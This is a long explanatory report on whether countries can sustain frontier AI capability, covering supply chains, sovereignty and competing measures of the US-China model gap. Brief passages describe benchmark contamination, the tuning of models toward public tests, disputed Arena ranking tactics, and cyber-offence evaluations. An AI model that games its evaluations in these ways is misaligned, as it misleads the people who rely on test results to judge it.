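# Whether nations can sustain domestic frontier AI capability once competitors close the gap

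## What does it mean for a country to have frontier AI of its own?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. In the United States, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini belong to this class. In China, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek build the closest rivals. Because capability keeps rising, models eventually fall out of this class, so a country has frontier AI only as long as developers within its borders or under its control keep training new ones.

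Followers have tended to match each advance in frontier AI within months. Governments therefore want to know whether a country can keep this capability when rivals are close behind, and whether it could rebuild the capability after losing it. Both answers depend on what a country possesses when it has frontier AI. That is harder to define than it is for an oil field, because the chips, machines, staff and customers behind any one model come from many countries.

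### How developers train and serve a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn input text into output. Training sets those numbers. In pretraining, the longest stage, the developer feeds the model trillions of fragments of text and adjusts the weights so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next fragment. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. All this takes compute, a term for both the amount of calculation and the chips that perform it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in its *Topic Overview* (2026) that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply.

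A South Korean model, A.X K1, shows the steps on a modest scale. It was built by a consortium led by SK Telecom, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which presents an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The consortium gathered about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and pretrained the 519-billion-parameter model for some 73 days on 1,024 and later 1,536 Nvidia chips. Frontier compute is far larger, and *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) takes a cluster of 100,000 chips as its working unit in 2026. Such a cluster costs three to five billion dollars and could in principle complete the Korean project's pretraining in about a day.

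After training, the developer serves the model by running the finished weights on chips in a data centre to answer each user's request, a process called inference. Users of a closed model never hold the weights and can only send requests to the developer's service or to a cloud company that hosts it. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which was released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. The developer of an open-weight model cannot take back copies already in circulation or stop the people who hold them from training the safeguards out. Meta and other American companies pioneered open-weight releases, but Chinese companies now lead them.

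### The layers of production, and who holds them

Production starts with the machines that make chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a survey of the whole production chain by the research firm Rhodium Group, treats the United States, the rest of the G7, the EU, South Korea, Taiwan and a few other partners as one bloc. It finds that this bloc has a monopoly on the most advanced equipment and on chip-design software. The bloc's toolmakers include ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan and KLA in the United States. Foreign suppliers still hold roughly three-quarters of China's equipment market, though Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly there. One of them, Naura, covers nearly every step except lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon.

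American companies, Nvidia above all, design most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity in its most advanced processes is more than eleven times what Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can produce with their best process. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply about 85% of it, and the American company Micron supplies the rest. US export controls bar the sale of this memory to China. China has the advantage further upstream, as the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic materials that Rhodium Group examined, including several that chipmaking equipment requires.

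Data centres and power form the third layer. American companies outspent Chinese ones on AI data centres by about ten to one in 2025, but Rhodium Group projects that by 2030 China could power the equivalent of 280 gigawatts of data centres fitted with American hardware, more than double the US figure. But Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so relying on it would cut China's equivalent capacity to about 110 gigawatts.

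American and Chinese companies do almost all frontier model training. Deployment, the last layer, happens everywhere, but most countries reach frontier models through the APIs and clouds of foreign firms. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan are the hardest countries to replace in the early layers, but none of them has a frontier developer. The United States has the strongest models but cannot make its own best chips in quantity.

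### How concentrated compute and top models are

CNAS says that 90% of the compute for developing and running frontier AI is in the United States and China, a figure other writers repeat. CNAS last updated its index in August 2026, but the figure comes from Epoch AI's older estimate that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind that estimate, extrapolated the shares from a dataset that covers perhaps 10 to 20% of world capacity.

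Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to trace chips, and reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share may still be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same release, put it at 78% of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher, about 18%, if one counts chips without adjusting for their power.

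A third measure is who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate amounted to the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all China's compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) also cautioned that the Chinese figures in its own charts should be treated as lower bounds. These estimates measure different things and don't show a trend, but all of them put the US share at roughly 70% or more, and none puts China's share of computing power above 15%.

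Models are even more concentrated. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the April 2026 edition of the CNAS index, wrote that all fifty top-ranked models came from the United States and China. CNAS now writes "virtually all", based on the public leaderboard LMArena as of 30 July 2026. The softer wording suggests that a model or two from elsewhere has entered the ranking, but not that a third country has become a major producer.

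### Training sovereignty and inference sovereignty

Governments usually refer to domestic AI capability as "sovereign AI", a phrase that covers anything from a national language model to a rented data centre. The term is more useful when divided into two kinds of sovereignty. Training sovereignty is a country's ability to train frontier models under its own control. Inference sovereignty is its ability to run capable models on infrastructure it controls, whoever trained them.

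Securing inference costs a state far less than training frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could secure inference for its government and critical infrastructure for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, using open-weight or licensed models. Training at the frontier costs billions, needs gigawatt-scale power, and gets more expensive every year. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that frontier training is out of reach for states that start with little or no capability. However, inference sovereignty only protects access to existing models, and the foreign developer may decide not to release the next one.

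Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, argue that sovereignty is a matter of degree, and try to put this into a formula. They score a country's control over data (D) and compute (C) from 0 to 1, and define its model autonomy as

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC},

where x is spending on models, a is how much capacity each unit of spending buys, and θ is the strength with which data and compute reinforce each other. The last term disappears if either data or compute is missing, which captures their claim that a country lacking one of them will struggle to control its models. Yet the formula also lets a country approach full autonomy by spending on models alone, with no compute whatever, and nobody can train a model that way. It works better as an illustration of degrees than as a measure of any particular country. A point they make in words is more practical: a model that starts out under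 national control can drift out of it, as later updates and links to outside services bring in foreign dependencies.

### What makes a capability domestic

The usual test of whether a country has its own frontier AI is where the company developing it has its headquarters. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compared where companies are headquartered with where the work is done. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov note that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its work is enough to establish government control.

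Requiring domestic chips is a stricter test, and most countries fail it. A.X K1 is Korean in its developer, funding and language, but the consortium trained it on American-designed chips. Much of China's output was also trained on American-designed chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, a survey of developers' hardware disclosures, found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu AI, with documented training on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek has reportedly used them too, though its technical papers don't say so. Having a data centre within its borders does not by itself free a country from dependence on foreign companies. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud", a $3.5 billion project in the CNAS index, is located in the emirate and keeps government data there, but Oracle operates it and Nvidia supplies the chips.

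The people who build a country's models can leave, and they may not be its citizens. The American laboratories employ many foreigners, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. A country that depends on immigrants for its research workforce can lose part of its capability even if it keeps all its companies and data centres.

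The best criterion for whether a country has frontier AI of its own is whether the developer is subject to its law, because one government has already used that power to restrict access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including customers who used them through other companies' clouds. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the rule on Mythos, and on 1 July international access to Fable resumed. Allied governments had no say in these decisions. China also has export controls and could use them to restrict foreign access to its companies' future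 models.

Still, a government that can forbid a model can't necessarily produce one, so a reasonable standard has to include both powers. A capability is domestic to the extent that a country can keep it running and renew it without another government's permission. Keeping a model running is easier than renewing it, because installed chips work for years after a supplier cuts a country off. No country meets the standard for renewal. CNAS concludes that no country, including the United States, controls every input, and Brookings (2026) agrees. The United States depends on allies, and Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency on its own.

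### Three national situations

Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states. This division works for questions of access, but it is too coarse for asking whether a country can sustain frontier AI capability, because the two producers face different problems.

The United States leads in AI models, but its lead has been shrinking. When a rival catches up, the leader loses its exclusivity and may lose some customers, but its laboratories can still train models as good as anyone's. It loses the capability only if those laboratories can no longer pay for, staff or supply the next generation of models. China is close behind, with strong developers and ample electricity, but it has a small share of the world's compute and a chip supply that other governments can restrict. It has to stay close to the United States, or overtake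 it, with much less hardware.

No other country has a frontier developer, but their capabilities differ a good deal. South Korea can train a large model from scratch and makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, while Papua New Guinea has just announced its first sovereign AI project. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries and judges that all the models these projects have built from scratch lag far behind the frontier. The first decision for countries without a frontier developer is whether to seek training sovereignty at all.

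### Why people speak of reshoring

Reshoring means rebuilding an industry or capability in a country that once had it and lost it. It is a manufacturing term, and the example policymakers have in mind is chip fabrication, which the United States once led and is now paying to bring back. AI resembles chip fabrication in that a handful of companies work at the leading edge, each generation costs more than the one before, and experienced teams hold much of the know-how, which is hard to buy. A country that wanted to rebuild its AI industry would also need chips, and CNAS (2026) points out that new chip manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

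Reshoring frontier AI would mean that a country tried to return to frontier training after its developers had dropped out, so the term does not strictly apply yet. The United States has not lost frontier training, China is still trying to reach the frontier, and most governments with sovereign AI programmes are building a capability they never had.

A country that stopped building frontier models would also face a different rebuilding task from one that lost its chip factories. A chip factory is a fixed plant that makes a physical product, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, and the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. After two years away, a country could regain its old level with roughly an eighth of the original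 compute. Over the same two years, the cost of a frontier training run would have risen about twelvefold if it kept growing at the rate they give for the period since 2020. Catching up with rivals would therefore cost far more than staying level had cost when the country stopped, even though regaining its old capability would be cheap.

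## How is the gap between two countries' best models measured?

The gap between two countries' best models can be measured in test scores or in time. The score gap is the difference between the two models' scores on the same test on the same day. The lag is the time between when the leader reached a capability level and when the follower matched it, usually given in months. A customer choosing a model today cares about the score gap, while a government that wants to know how long a new capability will stay exclusive needs the lag. News reports often treat the two as interchangeable, although one can shrink while the other grows.

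### Why the score gap and the lag can diverge

Suppose A(t) is the leader's best score at time t and B(t) is the follower's. The score gap is G = A(t) − B(t). The lag L is how many months ago the leader had the follower's current score, so A(t − L) = B(t). If the leader has been gaining a steady v points a month, then L = G/v, so the same score gap means a shorter lag when the leader is improving faster.

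The gap in scores can shrink while the lag in months grows. A leader that gains 60 points a month and has a 480-point lead is eight months ahead. If it slows to 30 points a month for a year while the follower narrows the gap to 360 points, the follower will have only just reached the leader's score of a year earlier, so the lag will have grown to twelve months. Conversely, if a leader speeds up from 40 points a month to 80 and the gap grows from 400 points to 480, the lag falls from ten months to six.

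Percentage scores on a single test stop at 100%, so two models that both score 97% look equal even if one is much better at harder work. The main measures therefore combine many tests on a scale with no upper limit.

### How CAISI puts models on one scale

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI by late 2026) tests AI models for the US government. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) put the lag behind the US frontier at about eight months. It used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams of differing difficulty. In CAISI's version the models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. Model i has a capability θi, task j has a difficulty δj, and the probability that the model solves the task is

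p = σ(θi − δj), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI collected the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found the capabilities and difficulties that best fitted those results. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

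The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θi − δj). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, δj, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports capability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in odds, so a gap of G points multiplies the odds by 10^(G/400).

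CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had 10^1.15, or about 14, times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 50% of the time, and about 99% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 90% of the time. The difference is about 43 percentage points on the first task and 9 on the second. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, and GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are between about 11 and 18 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

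A fourteenfold difference in odds on each task looks smaller in the score for a whole test. Imagine a test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 95% of the easy half and 5% of the hard half, for a total of 50%. With 14 times the odds, GPT-5.5 would solve nearly all of the easy half and about 43% of the hard half, for a total of 71%. From the totals alone, its odds would seem to be two and a half times as good.

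CAISI turns scores into months by finding the earlier US model that a Chinese model matches. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI also draws a straight trend line through each country's record-setting models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, the lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to support reasoning.

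Thirty-five models is a small sample for a method designed for large groups of students. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 18,000 test conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The estimation tools that could handle large benchmarks sometimes ranked models unreliably when there were few models or when the models' capabilities were unevenly spread. This is a reason to distrust small differences on such scales. It doesn't show that CAISI's ranking is wrong, and a 460-point gap is far outside CAISI's stated margins.

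### How Epoch AI builds its index and dates a lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The research behind it is Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who wanted to compare models over periods longer than the useful life of any one test. The formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, resembles CAISI's but has an extra term:

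expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. An eight-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about 1.9 on WeirdML and 5.4 on ARC-AGI. A gap on Epoch AI's scale therefore has no single conversion into odds, unlike a gap on CAISI's.

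Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together, using only benchmark scores and not release dates, countries or compute. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Epoch AI measures China's lag by taking the best Chinese model available on a given day and finding the last date when the leading US model was no better. It treats models within one point of each other as equal. On 16 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 145.3 points. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, was more than a point better, at 146.8, so the lag was eight months. The score gap that day, measured against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was 8.7 points. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly, so averages over a period are more informative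 than the figure for any one date.

The measured lag also depends on the rule for ties. When Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models for January to May 2026, it counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated estimates from resampled data. The average lag under this rule was four months. It would have been six if the open-weight model had needed a higher score outright. The average score gap was 8 points, close to the December figure for China, but the lag was shorter than China's even under the stricter rule. The two calculations compare different groups, though most leading Chinese models are open-weight.

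### What a 39-point lead on the Arena means

The Arena leaderboard (the LMArena ranking that CNAS used to count top models) relies on human votes instead of tasks with right answers. Visitors put a request to two unnamed models and choose the better response. The site turns the votes into Elo-style scores. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected share of the votes between them is

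1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), recorded 1,503 points for the top US model in March 2026 and 1,464 for the top Chinese one. With a 39-point lead, the US model should win about 56% of comparisons between the two. Stanford HAI expressed the lead as 2.7% and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Fortune (2026) repeated that the US model led by "just 2.7%".

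The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, a ratio that means little because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If the site added 1,000 points to every model's score, each model would win as many comparisons as before, but the lead would fall to 1.6%. A 56% win rate does suggest that voters find the two models nearly equal. It doesn't show that the models are equally good at long or difficult tasks, where a casual voter may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible one. The Arena's 39 points also can't be compared with CAISI's 460. Both scales equate 400 points with a tenfold change in odds, but the Arena uses the odds of beating another model in a vote, while CAISI uses the odds of solving a task.

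Other percentage estimates use different scales. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford HAI's percentage was in single digits for much of that period, so joining the two series would produce a trend that appears in neither.

Developers can also adapt to the Arena. Stanford HAI cites Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025), who argued that companies could test or swap model variants without a public record, and that training on Arena-style data improved results on Arena-based tests. Critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to improve its ranking, which Meta disputed.

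### How the choice of tests drives the answer

If models differed only in a single general capability, the choice of tasks would hardly matter, because task difficulty would cancel out of the comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on these methods, calls this property "test-free measurement". CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how far real models depart from this assumption.

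| Domain | Test | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes | 71% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | No | 78% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Yes | 100% | 97% |
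| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Yes | 99% | 96% |

On the three high-school mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, it was 34 points behind. A tester who used only one of these two kinds of test would have reported either near parity or a wide US lead, depending on which they chose.

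Even a single tester can find different lags for the same model, depending on the task. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar overall to a US model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber tasks it was similar to a US model from February 2026, a lag of about four months. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single distance because one number doesn't show which capabilities the follower has matched. The set of tests also changes over time. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include a new cyber test and no abstract-reasoning test, so the eight-month lag it reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro and the six-month lag for GLM-5.2 come from different sets of tests.

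### Contamination and self-reported scores

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions, so its score partly reflects memory. A developer can also tune a model towards the kinds of problems in a well-known test without using the actual questions. Both raise scores on public tests more than on private ones.

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked for this effect by comparing open-weight and closed models on nine public and eight private benchmarks. The open models lagged by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. CAISI's software results fit this pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on the unpublished PortBench. But private tests can also differ from public ones in difficulty and subject, so contamination may explain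 only part of the difference. Contamination also can't easily explain the wide gap on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose tasks are public.

Developers' own reports tend to put their models closer to the frontier than outside evaluations do. DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 Pro was about level with two-month-old US models, while CAISI's suggested it was about level with eight-month-old ones. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the disagreement seems to come largely from the choice of tests rather than from false scores. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A long list of tests can still be selective. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot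 AI's announcement of Kimi K3, all of which Moonshot had chosen.

### How testers run the models

A model's score also depends on how much work the tester lets it do. For tasks that require many steps, CAISI gives each model a budget of one million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. Output tokens count in full, new input tokens at 23%, and all input tokens, including text the model rereads, at a further 2%. A model that wrote 400,000 tokens, took in 600,000 new ones and processed 20 million input tokens in all would use 938,000 of its million. Each model gets the same token budget, but one that costs less per token could do more work for the same money, so a comparison at equal cost might produce a different gap.

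Prompts also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai when it gave GLM-5.2 the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. That drop is larger than the difference between the models on any of those tests.

A larger dispute concerns the software around the model, known as a scaffold or harness, which lets it run commands and see the results. CAISI uses the same simple harness for every model. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that this understates what models can do, because developers train them to work inside richer tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode. As evidence they cite Bun, a widely used programming tool that has been ported from one language to another with a million lines of changes, which is work that benchmark results suggest models can't do. They want testers to use a harness and prompts suited to each model.

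That would raise scores, but it might not narrow the gap, since closed models would benefit too. CAISI used a common setup to keep scores comparable, because with different harnesses a tester would be measuring the harness along with the model. CAISI did use the developers' recommended settings, and checked its installation of the open-weight models against the developers' published results. Open-weight models need this check more than closed ones, because the tester has to set up the servers and can make mistakes that lower the score.

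Safety filters affect the comparison in the other direction. When CAISI tested the capabilities of GLM-5.2 and the US models, it switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which would have blocked some cyber requests, but left all models' built-in refusals in place. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also switched off system-level safeguards for their joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The results fairly measure what American developers have built, but they overstate what an ordinary customer can do with the US models, and so overstate the difference between the products on sale.

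### Models that testers never see

Public measures cover only the models that testers can access. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, so the true gap between closed and open-weight models may be larger than its index shows. Chinese developers could also hold models back, though most of the leading ones publish their weights.

Leaving out one model can change the measured gap a lot. In CAISI's July 2026 results on ExploitBench, which tests how well models develop attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. If CAISI had been unable to test Mythos Preview, the measured US lead would have been 19 points (using unrounded scores) instead of 36.

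The choice of date causes a similar problem. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI counts from the release. Counting from the announcement would have made the December 2025 lag almost twelve months instead of eight. A release date marks when customers could first use a capability, so it is always somewhat late for a government that wants to know what a country's laboratories can do.

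### Objections to CAISI's method and interests

Brand and Lambert think CAISI's 460-point gap exaggerates the difference. They trace it to three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On the other six, DeepSeek V4 Pro was never more than seven points behind GPT-5.5. Because domains are weighted equally, the first three tests carry half the weight if one counts only the nine tests in the evaluation, while the three mathematics contests together carry a fifth. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each make up a whole domain, and PortBench makes up half of one.

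Two of the three also have technical weaknesses. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the statistical model to estimate the rest. It also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the test's official leaderboard. Brand and Lambert add that Epoch AI's index shows a gap of roughly three to seven months since early 2025. Brand believes open models are closer to closed ones in practice, while Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead.

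In CAISI's defence, any useful measure will depend heavily on harder tests, because tests on which every strong model scores above 90% can't reveal much difference between them. CAISI also committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, though the set could still have happened to favour American strengths. But the LessWrong post, which used different tests, also found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks. Epoch AI accepts that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and that its index may therefore understate the gap. Eight months is a plausible estimate of the gap on difficult and unfamiliar work, but a less convincing one for DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities as a whole.

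CAISI is open to the objection that it has an interest in the results, because it is an American agency judging America's competitors. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China. It is also the AI industry's main point of contact with the US government. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the evaluation clearly showed that "American AI dominates". He also said the department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership".

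CAISI has nonetheless published findings that favour Chinese developers. Its May evaluation reported near parity in mathematics and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable US model on five of seven tests. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind Epoch AI's index, and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index. Epoch AI also publishes its code, so outsiders can check how the index is calculated. They can't rerun PortBench, because CAISI keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so they have to trust CAISI on one of the tests that most affect its result.

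## How large are the gaps, and are they closing?

Epoch AI's index and CAISI's scale both put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. Stanford HAI, whose comparison relies on users' votes, considered the gap effectively closed by March 2026 and noted that American and Chinese models had alternated in first place since early 2025. Sources also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. Analysts reported a record-low gap in October 2026, but by early December another measure, which used a different test and different units, showed that the gap had grown by half in six weeks.

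### The record from 2023 to 2025

American developers built every model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index between 2023 and the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months.

Chinese commentators often describe a more dramatic change. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough cut the gap to two to three months. Epoch AI's figures support neither estimate. They show that the lag since 2023 has ranged from four months to just over a year.

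The lag also depended on the kind of work. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at that time. It scored 93% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, slightly more than GPT-5. It did worse on agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps without help. On SWE-Bench Verified it scored 56%, while Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, scored 67%. On CVE-Bench, a cyber test, Kimi scored 51% and Opus 4 scored 67%. Moonshot was therefore still more than five months behind in software and cyber work.

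### Spring 2026

In the first months of 2026, Moonshot slightly reduced how many months it lagged behind American labs, but not the gap in scores. Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, still below GPT-5, which was almost six months old. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, passing GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. Meanwhile, the top American score rose from 154.2 to 157.7, so Moonshot stayed about six points behind. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and widened the gap to almost eight points. Epoch AI's margins of error are wide (148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6), so changes of a point or two mean little.

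Estimates differed more sharply for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, also from April. DeepSeek said it was three to six months behind the leading models, crypto.news reported, while CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind. CAISI's chart also showed the gap between the two countries widening. The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap. Moonshot's scores on Epoch AI's index fit a constant gap better than a widening one, though they cover only a few months.

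### Open-weight models and cyberattacks

The clearest evidence that the gap is narrowing concerns cyber capability, which governments track because a model that can find and exploit software flaws can help attackers. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for this since 2023. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed ones by six to ten months. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in April and June 2026, lagged by four to seven months.

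The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, at four levels of difficulty, from those suited to a technically minded novice to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

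The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model attacks from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber capability even when new. V4 Pro therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this range, which is outside the span the institute gives for the two models together.

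The narrowing is well supported for short tasks but much less so for long attacks. The institute regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of cyber skill or planning ability. The trend's 2025 baseline comes from internal tests that outsiders can't check. However, the institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

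GLM-5.2 matched the American models of February 2026, but in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances in cyber capability the institute had ever recorded. A short lag behind the February models did not show that Chinese developers could match the April models as quickly.

### GLM-5.2 and the change of tests

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months in cyber, which agrees with UK AISI's result on short tasks. CAISI's overall lag was eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2, so China seems to have narrowed the gap by two months between April and June.

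The scores of the two Chinese models make this doubtful. CAISI reported results for both on eight tests, and they scored within about two points of each other on seven. GLM-5.2 was slightly better at fixing software faults (75% against 74% on SWE-Bench Verified) and slightly worse on PortBench (42% against 44%). Its only clear lead was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a cyber test, with 39% against an estimated 32%. If GLM-5.2 had been no better than V4 Pro overall, its lag would have been about ten months, because it came out almost two months later. Much of the apparent gain may come from CAISI's change of tests, since CAISI dropped an abstract-reasoning test on which V4 Pro had done badly.

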